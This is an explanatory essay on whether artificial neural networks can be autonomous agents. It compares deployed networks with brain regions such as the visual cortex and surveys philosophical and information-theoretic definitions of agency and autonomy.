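# Whether artificial neural networks can be autonomous agents: bodies, self-replication and decision-making

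## Neural networks and brain regions: what is being compared

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Such networks sort images, translate, write software and produce the replies of chatbots, and companies now sell systems built on them as "AI agents". Philosophers and biologists use the word "agent" for a thing that acts and is more than a place where events happen. Whether any of these systems is an agent in that sense is disputed. A region of the brain also turns inputs into outputs, often with great sophistication, yet few people would call it an agent. Some writers think that current networks have more in common with a brain region than with the animal it belongs to.

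### How a trained network works

The basic unit of a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. A layer contains many of these units, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the engineers stop training and save the weights as a file.

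A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes these tokens. A table of learned numbers converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second layer, which combines and enriches the information at each position. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later layers combine the two and retrieve associated information, such as basketball, which another attention step carries to the last position. A final table converts the last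 vector into a probability, for every token in the vocabulary, that it comes next.

At that point the network's computation is finished. Ordinary software draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If θ is the weights and x₁, …, xₜ are the tokens so far, the network computes f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ). The software then picks xₜ₊₁, and the network computes f(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁; θ) with the same θ. Producing a paragraph therefore takes many separate runs.

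The text grows from one run to the next, as does a store of intermediate results called the KV cache, which later runs reuse. In an interview with Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that the weights of one version of Meta's Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while the cache grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token of a conversation (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Karpathy likened the cache to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago.

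Nothing in this loop changes the weights, and engineers have several reasons to leave them alone. Further training on new material can damage abilities a network already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The standard approach, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, therefore confines learning mostly to a training stage before release. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) also cites the price of training hardware and the new safety evaluation that each update requires. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that test reports and certifications refer to one exact file, so a changed file needs new ones.

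A system can still improve with use while its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that makes memory software, gave a language model an external store in which it recorded short rules after each simulated conversation with a bank customer. The success rate of the model Mistral Large rose to 1.6 times the baseline when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it received corrections after failed attempts.

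Researchers are also trying to change weights after release. Liu and colleagues wrote new facts into the small gaps that rounding leaves between stored values, so that rounding again restores the original file. Google Research has published a method with an offline "sleep" phase that moves recent information into the weights, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. A preprint covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them without training, and that its accuracy on held-out maths problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in the best case. However, each session started from the original weights, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Weights are thus fixed by present practice, and an argument that treats fixed weights as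 inherent to neural networks could soon be out of date.

### Four things that "the AI" may mean

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) objects to sentences about what "the AI" thinks or wants because they presuppose one thing unified enough to think or want. The same objection applies to sentences about what "the AI" does. For example, a traveller who asks an airline's chatbot to change a booking might later say that "the AI" changed it.

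The traveller might mean the weights, a file that is identical for every customer and does nothing while stored on a disk. A better candidate may be the running instance, which is one execution of the network on this conversation, with the text and cache it has built up so far. The instance only produced text, while other software, called the runtime, recognised part of that text as a command, sent it to the booking system, returned the result to the network and stopped when the job was done. The industry uses the term "AI agent" for a network together with a runtime that lets it take many steps with tools, but this trade name doesn't settle whether the combination has agency. The broadest candidate is the company's whole service, including its data centres, staff, filters and perhaps several different networks.

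Philosophers have drawn up similar lists, mostly to ask where a mind might be. Hardware is a poor candidate because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, an example Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin favour the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation wherever the computing happens, though they also take seriously two views that centre on the character a model adopts. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" bound to threads of conversation. A thread can continue across different networks, such as when a service passes a hard question to another model.

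Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, sees no need to choose between the candidates. The word "I" in a chatbot's reply may refer to the underlying model in one sentence and to a single conversation in the next, and users cope. This ambiguity is a problem for questions of agency, because one candidate can lack a property that another has. In a study of learning, for example, Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each consult the store of rules built with the other, and both did better than with no store. The lessons were in neither model's weights but belonged to the network with its runtime, and they could be transferred to a different network.

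### The primary visual cortex

We can make the same inventory for a piece of brain. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is a sheet of tissue at the back of each half of the brain. Signals from the retina travel along the optic nerve to the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and from there to V1. Many V1 neurons fire most strongly when an edge of a certain orientation falls on a certain part of the visual field, so activity across the sheet forms a rough map of local contours. V1 also receives a great deal of feedback from other parts of the cortex. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) presents a theory in which predictions from frontal or parietal cortex strengthen some features of the incoming signal and leave others weak.

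V1's output, like its input, consists of electrical impulses. Most go to other visual areas, some return to the thalamus, and some reach the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to steer the eyes. No fibre runs from V1 to a muscle, so when a walker ducks under a branch, V1 carries out an early step in a long process that leads to the movement.

The cells of V1 are alive and repair themselves, but they need oxygen and glucose from the blood, which arrives mainly through the posterior cerebral artery. This supply depends on a heart, lungs and gut that V1 does not control. The tissue holds almost no reserve, so it stops functioning within seconds if the blood stops flowing.

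The strengths of V1's connections correspond to an artificial neural network's weights, and V1's impulses correspond to the network's inputs and outputs. The rest of the animal corresponds to both the runtime and the data centre.

### Where the comparison comes from

Early artificial networks were simplified versions of the cerebral cortex, as Aru and colleagues note, although engineers have since reshaped them for other purposes. Neuroscientists later used trained networks as models of single brain areas. They show the same pictures to a network and an animal, then test how well the activity of the network's units predicts that of the animal's neurons. Networks trained to recognise objects tend to develop edge detectors in their early layers that resemble those of the primary visual cortex (V1). Karpathy told Patel that the field could perhaps put a check mark next to the visual cortex,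 which left open what to do about the other parts of the brain.

With language models, the comparison moved to other brain regions. Cognitive World's *Large Language Models* quotes researchers who consider these models promising scientific models of "one piece of the human cognitive toolbox", the formal processing of language, but poor models of human thought. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko reached a similar position by studying the brain. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), she described a set of frontal and temporal areas that stores the links between words and meanings and would be about the size of a strawberry if gathered together. It responds as strongly to grammatical nonsense as to sensible sentences, and thinking happens elsewhere. Asked whether everyone has something like a language model in their head, she answered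 "pretty much", referring to early language models.

In *How LLMs are and are not like the brain*, the newsletter writer Sam (2024) compares language models with the association cortices, large brain regions that encode how things in the world relate to one another. In a person, the goals of speech come from the rest of the nervous system, including the gut, and the association cortices are one step in a loop of perception and action. Sam describes reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, as a module that adjusts each word as the model writes. In most chatbots, it instead changes the weights before release, but this correction doesn't affect the point about where a person's goals come from.

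Karpathy's comparison is looser. He called the transformer "some piece of cortical tissue", compared the written reasoning of recent models to the work of the prefrontal cortex, and saw no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus (important for memory) or the amygdala (important for emotion). In his comparison, a language model resembles several parts of a brain, with others missing. A current language model can also take in a whole book, while Fedorenko's network handles perhaps eight to ten words at a time. Unless it is meant only as a claim about something other than ability, "a single brain region" therefore understates what a language model can do.

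The comparison also does not hold up well as a claim about structure. *Lost in Translation* (2024) warns that comparisons between language models and the brain often stop at inputs and outputs, which can mislead. The word "layer" also means different things in brains and networks. The scientist Adam Marblestone explained to Patel that any one spot of cortex has six layers of tissue, whereas the layers of a network are more like whole areas connected to each other. V1 would then correspond to one stage of an image network, not the whole network. The cortex and thalamus form dense loops, while signals in a language model go one way through the stack of blocks within a single run and loop back only when the output returns as input.

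Brains and language models also differ in timing. Shanahan observes that pausing a language model between two tokens, for any length of time, does not affect the eventual text. A child's brain cannot pause while the child is catching a ball. The connections in a living brain also keep changing with experience, while the weights of a deployed network usually do not.

The comparison between V1 and a deployed network holds only for their position within a larger system. Each does one kind of processing, and the larger system supplies the inputs, uses the outputs and keeps the processing going.

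### The argument

That point supports a short argument against calling networks autonomous agents. The version below is reconstructed from several strands of the debate, and no single author has put it this way.

1. An autonomous agent maintains itself, can reproduce and makes its own decisions.
2. A brain region embedded in an animal does none of these things independently.
3. Deployed artificial neural networks resemble an embedded brain region in these respects.
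4. Deployed artificial neural networks are therefore not autonomous agents.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 states requirements for agency. If it only lists what familiar agents share, a network could lack all three and still be an agent. The argument doesn't logically need step 2, since step 3 could say directly that networks do none of these things. The brain region is useful as an example of intricate processing without agency, and so as a reason not to infer agency from impressive output.

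Step 3 causes most of the difficulty because it is unclear which of the four candidates it is about. A file of weights makes no decisions, but this does not show that a network with a runtime makes none, or that a company's service fails to maintain itself. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which examines a similar argument, therefore considers both the language model and the extensions that engineers use to turn it into an agent-like system. Step 4 is also narrower than it may sound, because a system that is not autonomous could still count as acting in some lesser sense.

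The answer matters for responsibility because, as Beckmann and Butlin note, people hold individuals responsible for their own actions and not for those of others. If no system built on a network is an agent, those who build, run and use the system remain to blame for any harm. The answer also matters for moral status, because protecting an AI system's welfare requires an identifiable entity with its own interests, and an entity without reasonably coherent desires or values may have no interests to harm.

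## What counts as an agent, and what makes one autonomous

The first step of that argument is that an autonomous agent must maintain itself, reproduce and make decisions. Published definitions of agency disagree on all three requirements. Some are loose enough to include a thermostat, and others exclude most animals.

Three simple cases illustrate the differences. A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in roughly straight runs and now and then tumbles into a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of certain nutrients is rising, so it drifts towards food. A conventional chess program looks several moves ahead along many lines of play, scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well.

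### Sensing, acting and pursuing a goal

To distinguish software agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser's *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses that environment and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. The last condition excludes much software. For example, a payroll program reads hours and prints payslips, which do not normally alter the hours it reads next month.

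A thermostat qualifies because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat reads next. The bacterium also qualifies because each run carries it into water with a different concentration. A chess program qualifies during a game, but not when it analyses a single position and stops. The phrase "its own agenda" is the weak point. A householder chose the thermostat's set temperature, and if that counts as the thermostat's own agenda, so does almost any purpose a machine serves.

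For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether something is an agent depends on how people can best explain its behaviour. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what it ought to do in light of them. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) state the condition in *Discovering Agents*: people can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective. A chess program easily meets this condition. An opponent who has never seen the code can predict that the program will recapture when its queen is taken, because a player who wanted to win would do so. The stance helps a little with the bacterium but adds almost nothing with the thermostat, since a description of the switch predicts the same behaviour just as simply.

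This test is loose because usefulness depends on what the observer already knows. Other researchers have made it exact by measuring how much knowing a system's objective shortens a description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that if a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress. They also object that the measure considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent whose aim is to stop the water.

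### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues themselves define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it does, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

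In their worked example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. Moving the cheese so that q = 0.1, or changing the ice so that p = 0.25, swaps these chances if done alone. With the changed ice, the mouse does best to choose left because it will probably slide right. The mouse passes the test if it switches its choice after learning of either change.

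In the formal version, each variable has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on the other variables. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is the ice, and the mechanism for its reward is the placement of the cheese. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records whether the decision rule changes.

Two more experiments separate goals from means, and decisions from other things that change. In the first, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it affects. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so position matters to it only as a means. If the cheese were cut off from its effects instead, the mouse would still adapt to where the cheese was placed, because the cheese's value does not depend on those effects. In the second experiment, the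 experimenter cuts all the effects of the choice itself. If the decision rule still responded to the cheese, it would not be changing for the sake of consequences, so the choice would not count as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best available policy, which no real mouse does. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also produce false positives. The system must also have a chance to learn of the change, so altering a single trial after the mouse has settled on its rule does not show whether the mouse would adapt.

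A thermostat alone does not count as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, because it does not adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent.

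The bacterium is in a similar position. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that resemble nutrients but that it cannot use, and an individual cell cannot detect that this brings no food. Natural selection could change the response over many generations, much as a designer could change the thermostat. Bacteria can also steer by changes in their own energy supply, and a cell that relied on this signal would adapt to at least some changes in the results of its swimming.

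Suppose a chess tournament reverses its rules, so that the player who is checkmated wins. A program with the usual goal written into its code will play as before, while one that takes the rules as an input will search for ways to get checkmated. The two programs may have played identical moves under the old rules, so the test can distinguish systems that look the same under ordinary observation.

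### Running the test on a frozen network

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to networks trained by reward. Most of these networks would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them, so the training process counts as an agent but the trained network generally does not.

Suppose engineers train a network to steer a car in a video game and then save the weights. If the left and right controls are later swapped, the network steers into the wall every time. If the engineers restart training, the algorithm changes the weights until the car stays on the road, without anyone having to identify the error. But if finishing a lap now damages the car, the algorithm will still produce networks that finish laps, because the reward is for finishing laps. The saved network adapts to neither change. Training can find new ways to get the same reward, but only the designers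 can change what is rewarded.

Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But if that process counts as part of the agent, a hammer together with its maker would also qualify, because the maker would have shaped the hammer differently if nails were different. In such cases the maker does all the adapting, so we learn little about the tool by calling the pair an agent.

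Language models are harder to classify, because a change can be described to them in text. Suppose a model reads, partway through a task, that the "save" and "delete" buttons have swapped places. It will probably press the other button from then on. On one description, nothing has adapted, because the network is still the same function and only its input has changed. On another, the text so far is part of the running instance's state, so the instance now has a different rule for responding to a request to save a file. Kenton and colleagues accept natural language as a way to inform a human about changed consequences, and a person who acts differently after being told about a change has still adapted. The second description treats the running instance in the same way, though the weights fail the test on either description.

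*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a network with a runtime that finds out about changes by experiment. The system alters a field in a business software record and checks what else changes. If changing the quantity on an order also changes the total, a rule probably links the two. The system writes each rule as a pair (c, e), where c is a condition and e is the change that follows, and it can add, refine or retire rules as the software changes. The language model stays fixed, so all the adaptation happens in the list of rules.

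This happens only in the first of two stages. In the second, the system answers questions from its finished list and can no longer experiment, so it would miss any rule that changed then. Even in the first stage, revising a prediction is not enough to pass the full test. A weather forecaster, for example, revises a forecast whether or not anyone acts on it. To show that such a system makes decisions in Kenton and colleagues' sense, an experimenter would have to cut off every effect of its answers, let it learn that they no longer had any effect, and see whether it stopped adapting them.

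### Learning, reasons and self-maintenance

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore explain these as responding to an environment, acting without constant outside direction, and changing behaviour through experience. An ordinary thermostat fails the last condition, and so does a chess program that plays the same way however often it loses. A thermostat that records when a household gets up and adjusts its schedule would meet it.

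Formosa and colleagues take the bacterium as their model of a basic agent because it constantly adjusts its activity to stay alive. They argue that current AI systems do not qualify because designers fixed their objectives and the systems cannot learn from experience as they go. The second reason has weakened, since a system can now improve with use by drawing on an external store of lessons, like the one Tablan and colleagues built. The first reason holds only if a goal that came from training cannot be a system's own, but a bacterium did not choose its goals either.

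By contrast, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) conclude in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that a bacterium is not an agent. In their model, three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals: what it has learned and achieved so far, what it can do, and its surroundings. The actions and goals then alter these factors in turn. A cat can decide whether to scratch the couch or push a glass off the table, and its past influences that choice, but it cannot decide whether to shed hair. A single-celled organism reacts to light as others of its kind do, regardless of its past, so it is not an agent on this model. Thermostats and ordinary chess programs are not agents for the same reason. A chess program that changed its play after each game would have its own history, but its programmers would still have set its goal.

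Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents. They thought an agent might come from a suitable combination of existing parts, such as Coscientist, a system that plans chemistry experiments, and the memory that other researchers had built for simulated characters.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also argue that agency has a threshold. John Symons and Syed Abumusab had argued that it is better to study agency in terms of dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that calling something an agent changes how people treat it, because people trust agents with responsibilities, whereas they only rely on machines and keep safeguards in place for them. This shows that people sometimes need a yes-or-no answer for practical purposes, but not that agency itself is all or nothing, since people trust a guide dog, a ten-year-old and a surgeon to different extents.

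Many philosophers require that an agent act for reasons, which on the usual account means acting on its beliefs and desires. A thermostat and a bacterium fail this condition. The chess program meets it only if Dennett's stance is enough to give it beliefs. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that such accounts take humans as the standard and exclude most animals. Kenton and colleagues also describe agents as moved by reasons, but they mean that expected outcomes change what the agent does. In a more demanding sense, a reason is a consideration that the agent can itself weigh and reject.

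Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out a different kind of definition in 2009, with three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity, so the boundary does not depend on where an observer chooses to draw it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is, at least some of the time, the source of its interaction with the environment, and adjusts that interaction instead of merely undergoing it.
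- **Normativity.** The system regulates the interaction according to norms that arise from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, it powers its own swimming, and it starves if it swims the wrong way for too long. A person's tremor shows why the third condition is needed. The movement comes from the person, who is clearly an individual, but the person is not regulating it towards anything. The thermostat arguably meets the second condition when it switches the heater. It fails the others because a factory made its casing and a freezing room counts as a failure only by the householder's standard. The chess program also fails them, since losing a game does not affect whether it continues to exist.

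| Requirement for agency | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts in pursuit of an agenda, and so affects what it later senses | Yes | Yes | Yes, during a game |
| People can usefully predict it from beliefs and goals | Barely | Partly | Yes |
| Would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects | Only with its designers | Mostly over generations | Only if it takes the rules as input |
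| Acts and forms goals in light of its own history | No | No | No |
| Acts for reasons | No | No | Disputed |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No | Yes | No |

The definitions do not form a single scale, since the bacterium satisfies the last requirement in the table but fails the two above it, and a machine could do the reverse. Engineers could therefore make a network much better at learning and reasoning without bringing it any closer to a bacterium's kind of agency. None of the definitions requires reproduction.

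### Three senses of autonomy

The term "autonomy" is as unsettled as "agency". Boden (2008) called it a buzzword in *Autonomy*, the introduction to a journal issue on the concept, and warned readers not to expect the contributors' clarifications to be consistent. At least three senses of the term matter for neural networks.

Operational autonomy is the ability to work for some time without human direction or correction. Formosa and colleagues contrast a self-driving car, which finds its own route, with a remote-controlled car, which needs a human to direct every movement. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil describe laboratories in which software forms hypotheses, designs experiments for robots to carry out, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. This kind of autonomy comes in degrees and is always relative to a task. A thermostat can run unattended for years only because its task is so narrow.

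Self-governance is the ability to act on goals or reasons that one can assess and then endorse or revise. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained it through desires about desires. He compared two drug addicts who both want the drug. One also wants not to act on this desire, so when he takes the drug anyway, he is moved by a desire he rejects. The other has no view about which of his desires he should act on. Frankfurt thought that the second addict lacks something essential to being a person, even though he may be very skilled at planning how to get the drug.

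One objection is that the higher desire needs its own authority, which an endless series of still higher desires could not provide. Formosa and colleagues also object that an oppressive upbringing can shape the higher desires too, so that a person sincerely endorses values which others imposed. Some philosophers therefore add conditions about a person's circumstances. Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. A man trapped in a pit lacks such a range, even if he reflects carefully on when to drink his last water.

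A system has biological autonomy if its own activity produces and maintains the organisation it needs to exist. *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez, 2008) starts from autopoiesis, the idea that a living system continually produces the components that in turn produce it. A bacterium has biological autonomy but not self-governance, because it cannot consider whether it should swim towards sugar.

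Something can also have one of the three kinds of autonomy and lack another. A self-driving car has operational autonomy, but it does not repair its own parts and cannot question its destination. A horse under a skilled rider maintains its own body while the rider directs nearly every step. A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine to breathe but may still consider a treatment and refuse it.

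The argument against calling networks autonomous agents draws on more than one of these senses. "Maintains itself" refers to biological autonomy, while "makes its own decisions" could mean either operational autonomy or self-governance. If a network with its runtime writes software for several hours without help, that is evidence of operational autonomy, but not evidence that the system endorses what it is doing or could keep itself running.

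### Measuring autonomy in bits

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tried to replace such distinctions with a number. They divide the world into a system and its environment and measure how much the system's next state depends on its own present state rather than on the environment's history.

The measure uses Shannon's entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which is the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after learning Z. The conditional mutual information I(X ; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z) is how much also learning Y reduces that uncertainty.

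Let Sₙ be the state of the system at step n and Eₙ the state of the environment. In the form that Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, give, the measure is

Aₘ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, Eₙ₋ₘ),

where m is how many earlier states of the environment one takes into account. This version suits a system that cannot influence its environment. For a system that fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues leave out the environment's history and use A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ).

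Take two systems that each hold one bit, and let the environment supply a fresh coin toss, 0 or 1, at every step. The first system copies its input, so Sₙ₊₁ = Eₙ. Once one knows the input, no uncertainty about the next state remains:

A₀ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

The second system combines the input with its own previous state. It keeps its state when the input is 0 and flips it when the input is 1. Suppose that it was equally likely to start in either state. Someone who knows only the input learns whether the state will flip, but not what it will flip from, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. Learning the present state removes it:

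A₀ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The copier is wholly under the control of its input and the combiner is not, so the scores seem right. However, A* gives the combiner 0 bits, because when the input is a coin toss, the next state can be predicted only from the present state and the input together. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised that such joint effects are a problem for their measure, since one cannot attribute them to the system or the environment alone. Ingel and colleagues split A₀ into the information that only the system's state provides and the information that appears only when one knows the states of both the system and the environment. For the combiner, the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1. They lean towards counting only the first part as autonomy, which would give the combiner the same score as the copier, but they treat the matter as open.

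Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, studied a more general pair of units with the values −1 and +1. The probability that the system moves to state s′ from state s, with the environment in state e, is

p(s′ | s, e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2s′(δ + αs + βe + γse)]).

Here δ is a fixed bias, α is the weight of the system's own past, β is the weight of the environment and γ is the weight of the two in combination. A very large β with the other terms at zero gives the copier, and a very large γ gives a version of the combiner. Raising γ made A* mostly disappear and increased the conditional measure, as in the one-bit example.

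A system can score high without anything that looks like agency. A lamp that blinks on and off regardless of its surroundings scores 1 bit on both measures, because its present state fully determines the next. Even a thermostat can score above zero if it leaves the heater as it is within a band of temperatures, as many do. If the weather sets the temperature at random and it falls within the band half the time, the thermostat's next state depends on its previous state half the time, and A₀ is 0.5 bits.

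These systems all have memory, and Bertschinger (2009), in the short research report *Autonomy*, also notes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, found the same link in small neural networks that had evolved in simulation to navigate a path. Networks that needed to remember the meaning of a cue scored about 1 bit, and those that did not scored about 0. The bit was probably stored information about the environment, and Albantakis suggests that it might vanish if the calculation included more of the environment's past. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

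The score also depends on the surroundings. Ingel and colleagues trained networks with memory to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1 while hiding the current number some of the time. A₀ accounted for only a small part of the information about the network's next state when the number was visible at least half the time, but for most of it when the number was hidden more often and the networks had to rely on memory.

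### Where the system ends

The measure requires someone to decide in advance what belongs to the system, and for a language model this decision can determine the result. Suppose a user types one question and the model writes an answer. If all the text, including the words the model has already written, counts as the environment, then the system is only the network's internal activity. The text so far completely determines that activity, so the score is 0 and the network behaves like an elaborate copier. The KV cache doesn't change this, because it can be recomputed from the whole text.

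Now let the model's own words count as its state and only the user's question as the environment. Because the runtime draws tokens at random, the same question can lead to many answers. Suppose each draw adds 1 bit of uncertainty. After 100 tokens, someone who knows only the question has 101 bits of uncertainty about the text one token later. Someone who can also read the text so far has only 1 bit, so the score is 101 − 1 = 100 bits.

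The weights and the answer are the same in both calculations. If the runtime always picked the most probable token instead, the question would determine the entire answer and the second score would also fall to 0. The 100 bits therefore come from a random number generator in the runtime, which few people would regard as the source of a system's autonomy. In a longer conversation, the model's words also influence the user's messages. Bertschinger and colleagues found that when influence runs both ways, observation alone does not show which side caused what.

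A brain region can also score well on this measure. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) excite and inhibit one another, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. Knowing V1's present state therefore helps predict its next state, even for someone who already knows what signal is arriving from the thalamus. Krakauer and colleagues explicitly allow parts of larger systems as candidates, such as organelles within cells and cells within bodies. Although V1 is part of an animal, it could easily score higher than a language model whose text counts as its environment.

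The scores also cannot identify the boundary between a part and the whole. Krakauer and colleagues prove that moving something from the environment into the system never lowers either measure. V1 and the thalamus together therefore score at least as high as V1 alone, and the whole brain scores at least as high as the two together. Similarly, a language model and its user together score at least as high as the model alone. Krakauer and colleagues suggest a penalty for size to stop the system from growing without limit, but the boundary would then depend on the size of the penalty.

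The measure can miss physical dependence. A quantity that never changes has an entropy of 0, so it cannot share information with anything. As long as the heart delivers a steady supply of oxygen, the supply adds nothing to the calculation, and V1 gets the same score as it would if it made its own oxygen. The same is true of a network and the electricity that powers its chips. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version of their measure, which relies on intervening in the system as well as observing it. This version would detect the dependence only if researchers included the blood or the electricity among the variables and then varied it.

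## Why a brain region is not an independent agent

Journalists and scientists often describe parts of the brain as if they were agents. Jasanoff's *Your Brain Is Neither Computer Nor CEO* cites a newspaper report of a neuron "smitten" by the actress Halle Berry. There are at least four reasons not to take such descriptions literally. First, words like "decides" may only make sense for whole animals. Second, a brain region has contact with the world only through other parts of the body. Third, the animal's needs determine whether a region is working well. Fourth, many regions take part in each decision. These reasons support different conclusions, and some are much weaker than others.

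### Whether a part can decide or perceive

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that most psychological words apply only to the whole animal. A woman can see a branch and decide to duck, but in their view it makes no sense to say that her brain sees or decides anything. They called the error of applying such words to a part of an animal the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They thought that "V1 sees the branch" is nonsense rather than false, because no experiment could confirm or refute it.

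Glock (2020), in *Minds, Brains, and Capacities*, defends most of this argument but thinks "mereological fallacy" is the wrong name for the supposed error. A fallacy is a bad inference, while the supposed error is applying a word to the wrong kind of thing. It is also not always wrong to apply psychological words to parts of the body, since Bennett and Hacker accept that a hand can hurt.

Glock therefore argues from behaviour. Certain behaviour, such as steering around an obstacle, counts as evidence of seeing, and this is part of what gives "sees" its meaning. Saying that something sees can then be true or false only if that thing could behave in such ways. A brain region cannot, so saying that it sees is neither true nor false.

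The philosopher John Searle objected that this confuses the evidence for a mental state with the state itself, since a person can be in pain and not show it. Glock agrees that pain and pain behaviour differ, but claims that "pain" would mean something else if no behaviour ever counted as showing it. This reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning. Many philosophers think science can discover what a word refers to, as chemists did with "water". On their view, neuroscientists might discover that perceiving also happens in places where nobody had thought to apply the word.

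Daniel Dennett replied that parts of the brain do behave a little like people, enough to justify using words like "believe" for them in a weakened sense. A young child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor without fully understanding what a doctor is. Dennett thought that part of a brain can likewise "sort of" believe that something is wrong to the right. Scientists can then explain a clever part in terms of simpler parts with even weaker beliefs, and so on until they reach parts that need only a mechanical explanation.

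Glock answers that if "sort of believes" describes something mental, Dennett still has to say what that is. If it means only that a process in the region helps to cause the person's belief, Bennett and Hacker can agree, because the mental word is then just shorthand. The child also fully believes simpler things, such as that there is a toy car in the room, and Glock thinks no part of a brain has even a simple belief of this kind.

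Carrie Figdor, another philosopher, takes the psychological words literally. She points out that the same mathematical models can describe learning or prediction both in neurons and in whole animals. Glock replies that Kepler's laws accurately describe how the planets move, but this does not show that the planets deliberately follow them.

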